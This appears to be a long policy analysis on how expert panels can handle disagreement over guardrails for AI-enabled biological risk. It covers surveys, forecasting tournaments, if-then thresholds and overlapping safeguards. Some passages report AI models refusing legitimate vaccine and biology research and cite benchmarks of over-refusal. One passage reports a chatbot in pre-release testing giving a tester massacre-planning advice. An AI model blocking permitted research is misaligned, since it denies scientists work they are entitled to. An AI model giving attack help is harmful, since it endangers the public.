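Averaging experts' answers works only when they are all estimating the same thing. A biologist and a security official who vote differently on a guardrail may disagree about how dangerous AI is. Or they may agree about the danger but disagree about how much research to give up for safety, or about who should pay. An organiser needs to find out what kind of disagreement it is, because another survey round helps with only some of them.

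### What each group tends to think

The most quoted recent figure on national security officials' views comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of those who answered the survey's optional section on chemical and biological weapons think AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development or will do so within two to three years. Of the survey's 111 respondents, 87% were current or former US government staff, but only 25 answered that section, so the 70% is about 17 people. Bettelheim and Owens presented the figure as the view of more than 100 experts.

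About half of those 25 people (52%) thought AI favoured attackers, 24% saw a rough balance and 12% thought it favoured defenders. In their written answers, some were alarmed that AI can design pathogens, while others thought producing and spreading them was still the real obstacle. They also disagreed about whether the main threat comes from states or small groups. The institute recruited people through its own networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who consider AI an important policy issue.

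Not all security experts want stricter rules. The Belfer Center at Harvard treats weak regulation as a threat to national security, but it says the same of excessive regulation because that could slow American medicine and AI.

Laboratory biologists have a reputation for being less worried. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the survey report, said she had found less agreement about the risk among people who build biological models or have laboratory experience (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). This was her impression from conversations, not a count.

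Before the Active Site trial, virologists gave higher estimates than biosecurity experts or superforecasters of how many novices would succeed with LLMs. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), Kaelber, a bioengineer who studies how viruses jump between species, criticises both "doomers" and dismissive biologists. Kaelber names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy among the dismissive biologists, but notes that both are AI experts with experience of designing synthetic viruses, so a panel can't attribute their doubts to ignorance of the technology. Kaelber thinks AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't invent entirely new ones or remove the need for laboratory supplies.

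Many biologists have also had guardrails interfere with their work. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the software company LatchBio, quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who said of using leading AI models in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* supports safeguards but describes its writer running into them during legitimate work on preventing disease. Biologists with this experience have good reason to ask how much a new guardrail will hinder their work, even if they think the danger is real.

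Biosecurity specialists disagree about which harms matter most. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours found ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat but worried about design tools, because they could produce dangerous sequences that synthesis screening would miss. Another thought AI was removing knowledge barriers faster than expected. A third had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a bioterrorist. The interviews date from July 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence of the range of opinion than of what specialists think about today's models.

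GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that researchers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents, because AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and people working in poorly equipped laboratories. A panel asked only about misuse would miss this disagreement about priorities.

Several of the largest AI developers stress the risk, though they might be expected to play it down. Anthropic points out that within a year its Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring comfortably above them on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that AI agents could help non-experts use biological tools and help experts cause greater harm.

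Staff at other developers have been more sceptical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from LLMs or biological tools. Four of its 13 authors worked for the AI developers Mistral and Cohere, including Cohere's research arm, and most of the others worked for universities. The paper reviewed trials by RAND (45 people) and OpenAI (100 people), neither of which found that LLMs significantly improved people's plans or knowledge compared with the internet alone. Models have improved a great deal since, so the conclusion is out of date. The paper's main advice, to study every step between an idea and actual harm, is still sound.

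Advocates of open science worry most about restrictions on data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes controlling access to a narrow band of new data, such as data linking a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five levels of data, with restrictions matched to the risk. Jassi Pannu, a senior author of both papers, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where anyone can download it anonymously.

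*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal in the *Science* article but raises one of the most useful objections to it. The proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and vaccine developers were using related data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

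The two sides are closer than the labels "security" and "open science" suggest, since both want most biological data to stay open. According to the abstract of the *Science* article, more than 100 researchers endorsed a general appeal about the use of such AI systems, made after a conference. Axios describes them as endorsing the framework itself, but their support for the appeal doesn't show that all of them would accept the framework's restrictions.

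Groups that disagree about the danger can still support the same measures. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked which use of AI would do most to reduce biological and chemical threats, the top answer was disease surveillance and early warning, at 36%. Kaelber considers defence against known viruses the cornerstone of any strategy, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) recommends investment in surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. A panel may find more agreement if it starts with such measures instead of debating how likely an attack is.

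### Disputes about fact

The dispute over whether a lack of hands-on skill still stops novices is a factual one. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that getting information is only an early step towards an attack, and that nobody had tested how it affected later steps. The Active Site trial then found no significant benefit from LLMs in the laboratory. Newer models no longer give some of the bad advice that held novices back, so the question is open again, and another trial could answer much of it.

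More survey rounds can help settle this kind of dispute if the organiser brings in new evidence between them. Before seeing that evidence, a biologist who believes novices will fail and a specialist who believes they will succeed can each say what success rate would change their mind. Without new evidence, another round may only repeat the argument. Most experts in the German-speaking Delphi study kept roughly the same answers after reading one another's reasons.

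People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the facts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) called the threat of AI-powered biological catastrophe "largely speculative" but wanted the government to update existing safeguards. Pannu told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and that preventing the worst case is worthwhile even if nobody knows when it might happen. An organiser who assumes that everyone sceptical of the risk opposes every guardrail will overlook possible agreements.

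### Disputes about value

It is a dispute about values when people disagree over how much research to give up for a given reduction in risk. In an invented example, two panel members consider a rule that would delay 200 research projects a year.

| | Member A | Member B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved a year, first estimate | 40 | 2 |
| Projects delayed for each life saved | 5 | 100 |
| Lives saved a year, after seeing new evidence | 10 | 10 |
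| Projects delayed for each life saved | 20 | 20 |
| Most delays the member would accept for each life | 50 | 5 |
| Vote in both rounds | For | Against |

The second round settles the argument about how well the rule works, but neither vote changes. Both members now accept that the rule delays 20 projects for each life it saves. Member A would accept up to 50 and member B only five, so they still disagree. If B's limit had been 25, the new evidence would have changed B's vote. An organiser who asks only for votes can't tell these cases apart, and may order a third round when there is no factual question left to settle.

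Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents separately to estimate the risk that AI causes a global catastrophe of any kind and to give the highest level of that risk they considered acceptable. Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate at or above their own limit. Those limits varied widely. A panel on biological AI could ask the same two questions about a particular guardrail.

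Tests of AI models can make the choice clearer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts biology requests into those that models should refuse for everyone, those they should answer only for verified researchers, and those they should always answer. It then measures how often models answer requests they should refuse and how often they refuse harmless ones. Suppose a stricter filter blocks 50 more dangerous requests but also 500 more harmless ones. A test can establish those numbers, but the panel still has to decide whether blocking the dangerous requests justifies blocking the harmless ones.

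Panel members may also disagree about how much weight to give different people's losses. Patients harmed by delayed vaccine research will never know that a rule affected them, while the victims of an attack are visible to everyone. Two members can agree on every forecast and still vote differently if one gives both groups' losses equal weight and the other puts preventing deliberate harm first.

### Disputes about who bears the cost

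Guardrails tend to draw broad support when someone else has to pay for them. In June 2026, a group including heads of major AI companies, critics of AI, life scientists and security experts called on US lawmakers to make synthesis screening and record-keeping mandatory. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls screening "a rare point of consensus".

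The legal duty, however, would fall on companies that sell DNA. A bill now before Congress would require them to screen customers and orders and keep records, according to SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*. The head of an AI company can therefore support the bill at little cost to the company. A panel can learn more from a DNA supplier's signature, because the supplier is agreeing to do the work. Even so, screening may well be the best measure available, and many signatories have no commercial stake either way.

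Two other positions have reasonable technical arguments behind them and also suit at least some of the people making them. Peppin and colleagues recommended concentrating on AI built for biology instead of on all general-purpose models. This would reduce the burden on companies like Cohere and Mistral and increase it for those who build biological tools, including universities. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that AI developers can monitor how their own agents use biological tools, but not how such tools are used more widely. It wants governments, tool developers and researchers to share the work.

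Some people disadvantaged by guardrails may not be on the panel. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user of OpenAI's forum complains that managed access could shut out ordinary academics in Brazil and elsewhere while favouring selected institutions. This is one person's complaint, but a panel drawn from major research centres might never hear it.

Further rounds don't settle these disputes either. A DNA supplier who learns that screening works twice as well as expected may support it more strongly but still want someone else to pay. Changing the proposal can help. One of the 80,000 Hours experts wanted the federal government to fund AI-based screening tools because DNA companies lack the money and expertise to build them. If a government paid for the tools and let every supplier use them, some suppliers might drop their opposition without changing their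 minds about the risk.

Most arguments combine all three kinds of disagreement. The argument about virus data involves a question of fact (whether a panel could lift restrictions fast enough), a question of value (how much delay to accept), and a question of role (who runs the panel and answers for its mistakes). The organiser can ask the members each question separately.

### What happened when experts and superforecasters argued

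The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, shows how much disagreement can remain after months of discussion. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams and tried to persuade one another. Each team wrote down the best case for its median forecast and reasons for plausible higher and lower ones.

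The biorisk experts' final median probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period was 10.25%, and the superforecasters' was 4%. For non-engineered pathogens, the medians were 8.14% and 3.63%. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that two of the arguments behind the forecasts for engineered pathogens concerned how hard it is to make one deadly enough and how likely anyone is to use it successfully.

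The organisers treated the question about human extinction from an engineered pathogen as an information hazard and asked it only in private surveys before and after the tournament. The hundredfold gap between superforecasters and biorisk experts on this question therefore doesn't show that discussion failed. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' forecast fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly. Only seven of the 14 experts completed the second survey, so a few dropouts could have affected their group's result.

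On the more specific questions, the experts expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050 and the superforecasters expected two, which is fairly close. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the experts' median was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. This is surprising because the experts had given higher probabilities of a pathogen killing 1% of humanity. They may have been thinking of a danger that the specific questions missed, or their answers may have been inconsistent. An organiser who sees this pattern should ask the experts to explain it before treating the higher forecast as a considered view.

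Forecasters could also disagree about future policy without noticing, because the questions asked for the overall chance of a disaster, which depends partly on what governments do to prevent it. Two people who agreed about the danger of an unregulated world could give different numbers because one expected strict screening and the other expected none. The tournament's organisers later suggested asking for risks under stated policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study did this, and its superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. The study's participants and questions also differed from the tournament's, so stating the policies may not be the only reason for the agreement.

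### Binding rules and self-regulation

Experts also disagree about whether governments should force people to follow guardrails. Sabra and colleagues list proposals for binding treaties and independent regulators with enforcement powers. They also list codes of conduct, including the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, and proposals that rely on scientists' self-discipline and voluntary acceptance of oversight. Other experts want a mixture of binding and voluntary measures.

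Countries already regulate biological risks differently. Nigeria has a national agency that regulates biological risks and laboratories. The United States has relied on voluntary screening guidance since 2010, but it is moving towards mandatory screening. Teran describes the first serious bipartisan legislation to require it, and the November 2026 policy is already a step in that direction. A panel's recommendation for "stronger oversight" could therefore mean a new law in one country and better enforcement of an existing law in another.

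The arguments for self-regulation and for legislation are partly factual. Self-regulation can start quickly and draws on scientists' knowledge of their own work, but it does little about a company or laboratory that refuses to take part. A law can bind those who refuse, but only within its territory, and it may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Panels can study how often voluntary codes change behaviour, but they are less likely to settle how far people should trust a government to decide what scientists may research.

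Members of an international panel may also disagree about how much international action can achieve. The German-speaking panel agreed on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. In the American survey, international coordination came last among the ways to reduce catastrophic AI risk, with 44% confident that it would work. The two panels answered different questions, so this is only weak evidence of a national difference. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the United States.

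### Evidence that some members can't check

Consensus is harder to reach, and harder to trust, when some panel members have seen evidence that others can't. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the chatbot alarmed him by telling him how to plan a massacre. Futurism notes that he would not give reporters the details. This was responsible, but it means outsiders have to trust his judgement of how dangerous the answers were.

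The companies interpret such transcripts differently. *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests* reports Google's reply that the transcripts came from older models and that much of the information was already public. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible text from what someone would need to act. A biologist could help judge who is right by reading the transcripts, but a panel can't print them in its report.

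Companies also have records that outsiders cannot see. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Kaelber stresses that the users hid which countries they were in. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence of significant research linked to "state actors of concern", but not of an imminent threat from Claude. A security official and a biologist could form opposite impressions from the same disclosure, and neither could check the underlying records.

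Several respondents to the American survey worried that government officials lack the expertise to test AI systems independently and so depend on what companies tell them. Officials, in turn, may have classified intelligence about threats that company experts and academics don't know about.

Secrecy can make agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose three members of a twelve-person panel have security clearance and say that secret evidence supports a guardrail. If the other nine trust them and vote in favour, the panel is unanimous, but it has at most three independent judgements of that evidence, and perhaps little more than one if the three saw the same briefing.

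An organiser can reduce the problem by first having everyone answer using only the public evidence. Members with access to non-public evidence can then answer again, and the report can give both results. For company records or dangerous transcripts, the organiser can ask two qualified outsiders with different views to examine the material privately and say only whether it supports the claim. Readers still have to trust those two people, but they no longer have to rely on the company or a single expert.

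### Four ways to report disagreement

Panels that can't agree have several alternatives to weakening the text until nobody objects.

| Remedy | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minority statement | A few members have a clear objection | Members with quieter doubts stay invisible |
| Separate results by sector | The dispute is about who bears the cost | Each sector may have only a few members |
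| Structured debate | The dispute is about facts | It can't settle differences in values |
| Several options | The dispute is about values | The government gets less guidance |

A minority statement is easy to include in a report and keeps an argument that a majority vote would hide. It is most useful if the dissenters say what kind of disagreement they have. Researchers can test a claim like "We think the rule would save two lives a year, not 10", but a minister who reads "we accept the estimate but would not delay 200 projects for it" can see that more research won't help. Writing a public dissent takes time and can damage working relationships, so the absence of one is weak evidence that everybody agreed.

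Separate results for each sector show whether support for a rule comes from the people who would have to follow it. If 90% of a panel supports compulsory screening but both DNA suppliers oppose it, a government should find out why before legislating. Unlike pooling results by sector, reporting them separately doesn't require anyone to decide how much each sector should count. But sector averages can hide disagreements like those among the biosecurity specialists, so the report should also show the spread of views within each sector.

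Results by sector also leave out the views of people who weren't invited. Edward You represented the FBI when officials prepared the 2010 screening guidance. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he writes that the group had plenty of expertise in biology, security and the DNA industry, and that it made good progress on identifying dangerous sequences but much less on working out what customers intended. He would now add people who understand logistics and relationships between customers and vendors.

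In a structured debate, opponents have to state each other's arguments fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 2022 tournament did part of this and left a useful record of the arguments, although the groups still disagreed. The debate about virus data could go further with an exercise in which an organiser gives a trial panel only the information that scientists had on 10 January 2020, asks whether it would lift the restrictions, and times the decision. Supporters of the proposal would have a reason to redesign the exception if the decision took three weeks, and critics would have less reason to fear delay if it took an hour.

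Where the members' values differ, the panel can offer several options and estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each. For virus data, the options might be to leave everything open, to restrict some new data until an expert panel lifts the limits, or to restrict that data but release it automatically once an outbreak begins. The report can then show how many members of each sector prefer each option, and why. Elected officials are better placed than biologists or AI companies to decide how much research the public should give up for safety.

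The choice of options can still steer the reader. If a panel puts a mild rule between doing nothing and an extreme ban, the mild rule will look like the sensible compromise whatever its merits. A panel can guard against this by letting each side write the version of the policy it would defend, then having all members estimate the effects of both. If they can't agree on those estimates, the report should give the range and identify who holds which view.

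## From agreed judgements to recommended guardrails

A panel that agrees AI makes biological attacks more likely may still not know what to recommend. Two documents from the summer of 2026 describe much the same danger, that AI gives more people abilities that used to take years of training, but they recommend different responses. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, mainly recommends investment in its update on AI, which the Atlantic Council published on 7 July. *Deterrence by Resilience*, by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, which Harvard's Belfer Center published six weeks later, recommends federal regulation, with compulsory testing before release and compulsory reporting of incidents.

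A recommended guardrail depends not only on the danger but also on what the writers think would work, what it would cost and how much they want government to do. Most reports leave out this reasoning, so a reader can't tell whether the experts agreed on it.

### Criteria for choosing

A panel can show how it moves from judgements to recommendations by judging every option on the same few criteria. The obvious criterion is the effect on risk, but that depends on who the attacker is. For a report published in August 2026, RAND's analysts sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with research close to America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), they concluded that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which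 has to be deterred. If a panel asks for a single effectiveness score, one member may be thinking of a lone attacker and another of a state.

Guardrails would also hinder some researchers more than others. Owens (2026) interviewed the RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Drug and biotechnology companies already keep many of their tools and data private, so new limits on access would mostly affect open tools and data from universities and research institutes. Guerra favours tiers of access, with only legitimate scientists able to get the riskiest datasets. How much this would hinder research depends largely on how long scientists have to wait for approval, which a panel can estimate.

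Feasibility depends partly on how long a measure takes to build and who has to act. The hardest of RAND's measures would take more than four years to build. A company can restrict its own model within days, while compulsory synthesis screening needs a law. RAND's analysts found that several of their measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

The last criterion is how easily people can get around the measure. If a guardrail applies only to private models, for example, people may switch to open ones.

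A panel shouldn't average its scores on these criteria, because a guardrail that does very badly on one can be ineffective even if it does well on the rest. Suppose screening stops 80% of dangerous orders at the suppliers that use it, and half of all suppliers do. If attackers picked suppliers at random, screening would stop 40% of dangerous orders. If they looked for a supplier that doesn't screen, screening would stop almost none, however cheap and practical it was.

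RAND researchers have tried parts of this approach. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop et al., 2026) collects proposals from a wide range of sources and prioritises them by feasibility and impact. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo et al., 2026) describes a two-day workshop that RAND held with the organisation Helena in January 2026. The 22 participants worked in small teams to develop measures, and considered what each depended on, how it could fail and what trade-offs it involved. An organiser with only scores would have to go back to the experts for that information.

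### When two guardrails stop the same people

Even careful scores can mislead if the panel scores each guardrail separately. In this invented example, a panel considers 100 attempted attacks and three guardrails: monitoring of AI accounts, synthesis screening, and customer checks at automated laboratories that do experiments to order. Monitoring would stop 60 attempts. Screening would stop 50, but monitoring would also stop 45 of those, mostly attempts by careless beginners. Laboratory checks would stop only 20, but monitoring would miss 15 of those.

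| Guardrails in place | Sum of the separate scores | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 60 | 60 |
| Screening | 50 | 50 |
| Laboratory checks | 20 | 20 |
| Monitoring and screening | 110 | 65 |
| Monitoring and laboratory checks | 80 | 75 |

A panel that picked the two highest-scoring measures would choose monitoring and screening, which together stop ten fewer attempts than monitoring and the lowest-scoring measure. Assuming that monitoring and screening work independently doesn't help much either. On that assumption, screening would stop half of the 40 attempts that monitoring misses, bringing the total to 80, but the true total is 65.

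The panel should therefore ask how many more attempts a measure would stop, given the measures already in place. For screening, the answer is 50 if no other measure exists and five if monitoring is already in place. Two experts who agree on everything else can give these different answers if they assume different starting points. The 2025 forecasting study avoided this problem by asking about a whole package of measures.

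Overlap has some value as a backup. If people find a way round the monitoring, screening still stops 50 attempts, while laboratory checks stop only 20. Here is how the two packages compare:

- Monitoring and screening stop 65 attempts when monitoring works and 50 when it fails.
- Monitoring and laboratory checks stop 75 when monitoring works and 20 when it fails.

The packages do equally well if monitoring has a 25% chance of failing. If the chance is higher, the panel should choose screening as the second measure. The panel therefore also needs its experts to judge how likely each guardrail is to fail completely, a question few surveys include.

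Both RAND and the think tank CSIS recommend several layers of defence. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that no single measure is enough and that the layers should act at different steps towards an attack. That is sensible, but the layers can still overlap. In the example, monitoring and screening mostly stop the same people even though they act at different steps.

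### How four documents made the choice

RAND's August report has the clearest reasoning of the four. Its analysts considered only events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, and focused on preventing a release. They recommend nine measures in four groups: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attacks. They count public health preparedness as deterrence, presumably because an attack is less attractive if the target can contain it. Because the analysts started from types of attacker, they could ask which types would get past each measure.

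Outside experts may have influenced the nine measures, since Guerra also helped write up the January workshop. But Owens and ScholarPeer both present the measures as the analysts' own argument, and neither mentions a vote by outside experts.

The Belfer Center consulted more widely. Besides their nine core advisers, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues drew on extensive interviews and meetings, including some with philanthropists who fund research in this field. Harvard graduate students did much of the research and some of the drafting, and five law students joined in 2026 to look for more legislative and regulatory options. The law students' involvement may help explain why so many recommendations would need a new law. Sherwood-Randall's team accepts that regulation has compliance costs and wants the government to keep checking its effects on innovation, which leaves much of the comparison between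 costs and benefits for later.

The Commission moved fastest, publishing its update 33 days after a public meeting called "Pandora's Prompt" on 4 June. The update makes AI the sixteenth priority in the Commission's biodefence programme and lists six areas for investment, without ranking them or estimating their costs. As evidence of uplift, the Commission cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had AI. It doesn't mention the Active Site trial, in which LLMs gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory. A reader who knew about both results might put more of the money into controls on laboratory work, where novices still struggle, or might be less worried.

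RAND's second document, from December, deals with when to act. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, Berke and colleagues, 2026) matches particular abilities of biological design tools to responses that policymakers could prepare beforehand. RAND started the project and paid for it from its own funds and donations. Participants at RAND's 2025 workshop in Paris had already supported the format, but people who support the format may still disagree with all of the thresholds.

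### If-then thresholds

An if-then threshold combines a named capability, the evidence that would show someone has reached it, and a response agreed in advance. Public health officials already use similar triggers. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls a 2023 alert that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi, who now sits on the Bipartisan Commission, said to wait, because his team had already decided that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

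The second example in this table is invented.

| Part | Bird flu, 2023 | A biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capability or event | The virus spreads steadily between people | The tool makes novices much better at a harmless stand-in task |
| Evidence | Emergency-room data, compared with earlier years | In a controlled trial, the tool at least doubles their success rate |
| Response | Brief the president and commit billions to vaccines and treatments | The developer limits the tool to verified users within 30 days |

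The format suits a panel that disagrees about timing. Suppose one member puts the chance that a tool will reach the threshold within three years at 80%, another puts it at 5%, and the response would cost $1 billion. The expected cost is $800 million by the first member's estimate and $50 million by the second's. Both can still sign without settling who is right, because nobody pays for the response unless the tool reaches the threshold, and at that point they would both want it.

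Agreeing in advance to limit access if a tool proves risky enough doesn't help with every disagreement. Someone who would oppose limits even if the tool doubled novices' success has no reason to sign. A sceptic may also sign because the agreement seems to require nothing of them, then dispute the evidence when the limits are due to take effect.

Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI. The first is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required an expert's judgement. The second is an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, placed with a DNA supplier or through an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He pairs these triggers with independent testing of models before release, tools for marking and tracing AI designs, and wider screening.

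The triggers and actions are less well matched than in the flu example. Officials would need the tracing tools to notice the second trigger at all, and might need independent testers to find the first, so those two actions have to come before the trigger. A panel that writes an if-then rule should separate the actions it wants now, to see when the threshold is near, from those it wants only after the threshold is crossed.

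#### When the evidence is disputed

A threshold is much less useful if people can argue about whether a tool has reached it. The Active Site trial shows how easily that could happen. Suppose a government had agreed in 2024 to act if LLMs doubled novices' success at the core laboratory tasks. The trial found no benefit on those tasks, but its margin of error was wide enough to include a doubling. People could then have argued, correctly, either that the trial had not shown a doubling or that it had not ruled one out.

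The rule therefore has to state what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the default is to do nothing, developers benefit from small or badly designed trials, because weak evidence never triggers a response. But researchers may lose access to a harmless tool under a default of acting, simply because nobody paid for a large enough trial. Anthropic acted in 2025 despite inconclusive tests of Claude Opus 4. A reasonable middle course is a temporary limit that ends on a fixed date unless a second trial confirms the result.

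The rule should also name who decides whether a product has passed the test. If the developer both runs the test and judges the result, critics won't trust a reassuring answer. The rule should also define the capability exactly. The argument over whether AI had designed viruses "from scratch" in 2026 would have been far more serious if a legal duty had depended on that phrase. Delay matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

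Even an undisputed trigger can come too late. If a measure takes four years to build and the trigger gives two years' warning, the country spends two years without it. Experts misjudged this kind of timing with the virology troubleshooting test. For slow measures, a panel should choose a much earlier trigger or recommend starting work now. Lee and colleagues include preparatory steps for policymakers alongside the responses.

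### Which guardrails recur

The table compares the main recommendations in the four documents. It relies on accounts by Owens and ScholarPeer for RAND's nine measures. A dash means that a measure is not among a document's main points, but the writers don't necessarily oppose it.

| Measure | RAND, nine measures | RAND, if-then | Belfer Center | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on DNA synthesis or other materials | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
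| Detecting misuse or sharing warning signs | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Disease surveillance or other preparedness | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Testing what models or tools can do | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on access to risky data | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Rules that depend on capability thresholds | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tracing where an outbreak came from | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Marking AI designs so that others can trace them | – | – | – | Yes |
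| Tax credits and legal protection for careful developers | – | – | Yes | – |
| Talks with China on reducing risk | – | – | Yes | – |

The broad labels make the documents look more alike than they are. On synthesis, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the law to require technical blocks in benchtop synthesisers and checks on customers and sequences, including what a sequence does. The Commission asks for investment in "adaptive" screening and monitoring, which a DNA supplier could welcome while lobbying against those legal requirements. The documents also use thresholds for different purposes. The Belfer plan uses them to determine which models and laboratories the rules cover, while RAND's December report uses them to determine when a response begins.

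Appearing in only one of the four documents does not make a measure worse. In this table, only the Commission recommends marking AI designs, but NTI's metadata project has much the same purpose. With a different set of four documents, marking could have looked like a common recommendation.

### The same people, consulted twice

The author lists and acknowledgements show that the four groups overlapped, so their agreement is weaker evidence of expert support than agreement among separate groups would be.

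Elizabeth Cameron co-wrote RAND's if-then report with five others. Under the name Beth Cameron, she was also one of the Belfer Center's nine core advisers and a contributing author, and she sits on the National Academies' newer committee. The nine advisers also included Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022, and Ernest Moniz, who ran NTI for several years. NTI co-hosted the Paris workshop that recommended if-then thresholds.

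The RAND documents also share contributors. Guerra, who led the work on the nine measures, wrote up the January workshop with Barbara Del Castello, who helped write the if-then report. Allison Berke worked on both the if-then report and the earlier ranking by Dettman and colleagues. That ranking used proposals from existing sources, so an idea that many people had already published had more chances to be included.

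The Commission is more independent, though not completely. Panjabi and Sherwood-Randall both worked in the Biden White House. One of the update's seven endnotes also cites an OpenAI post, published on the day of the public meeting, to support a recommendation that government and industry share information on threats. AI developers would benefit from that recommendation, though it may still be a good one.

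Shared evidence matters as much as shared people. The Commission argues for better screening partly because of a 2025 study in which protein design tools produced altered versions of dangerous proteins that most screening programs missed. ScholarPeer cites the same study to explain RAND's concern, and adds that the researchers later fixed the gap, which the Commission doesn't mention.

The overlap does not make the advice wrong, and it is sometimes smaller once the details are considered. Cameron wrote about attribution and global cooperation for the Belfer Center, so her role there does little to explain why it recommends controls on data. But a minister should treat the two RAND documents and the Belfer report as closely related sources, and the Commission as a partly separate one. The best supported recommendation is some form of control over synthetic DNA and other materials, which the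 Commission and the more closely connected groups all reached, though the documents differ on how strict it should be.

### What governments and developers have adopted

Synthesis screening has gone furthest, with the US policy of November 2026. It still doesn't bind every private supplier, a gap the Belfer Center criticised in the earlier rules. A Senate bill on screening did not advance between January and early October, according to Panjabi. The policy is also hard to credit to the 2026 reports, because official guidance on screening dates from 2010.

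Testing before release is still largely voluntary. The Commission noted in July that no federal framework required developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. On 6 October President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. An if-then rule would set both in advance.

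Developers have adopted some measures on their own. They have committed through the Frontier Model Forum to developing, testing and sharing safeguards against biological misuse. In August 2026 Anthropic said that protein design and other research biology abilities were not generally available in its most capable model, which amounts to managed access. Owens reported this in the same week that RAND's nine measures came out, so Anthropic can't have been following RAND's report. Anthropic also banned the accounts in the five cases of biological misuse that it disclosed in September.

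Governments have done least about if-then thresholds. Panjabi cites Bill Gates's warning that AI had crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attacks, and observes that no response followed because nobody had decided on one beforehand. The National Academies committee had recommended an if-then strategy in March 2025. Twenty-one months later, Lee and colleagues still found no mechanism that ties guardrails to specific advances in the technology.
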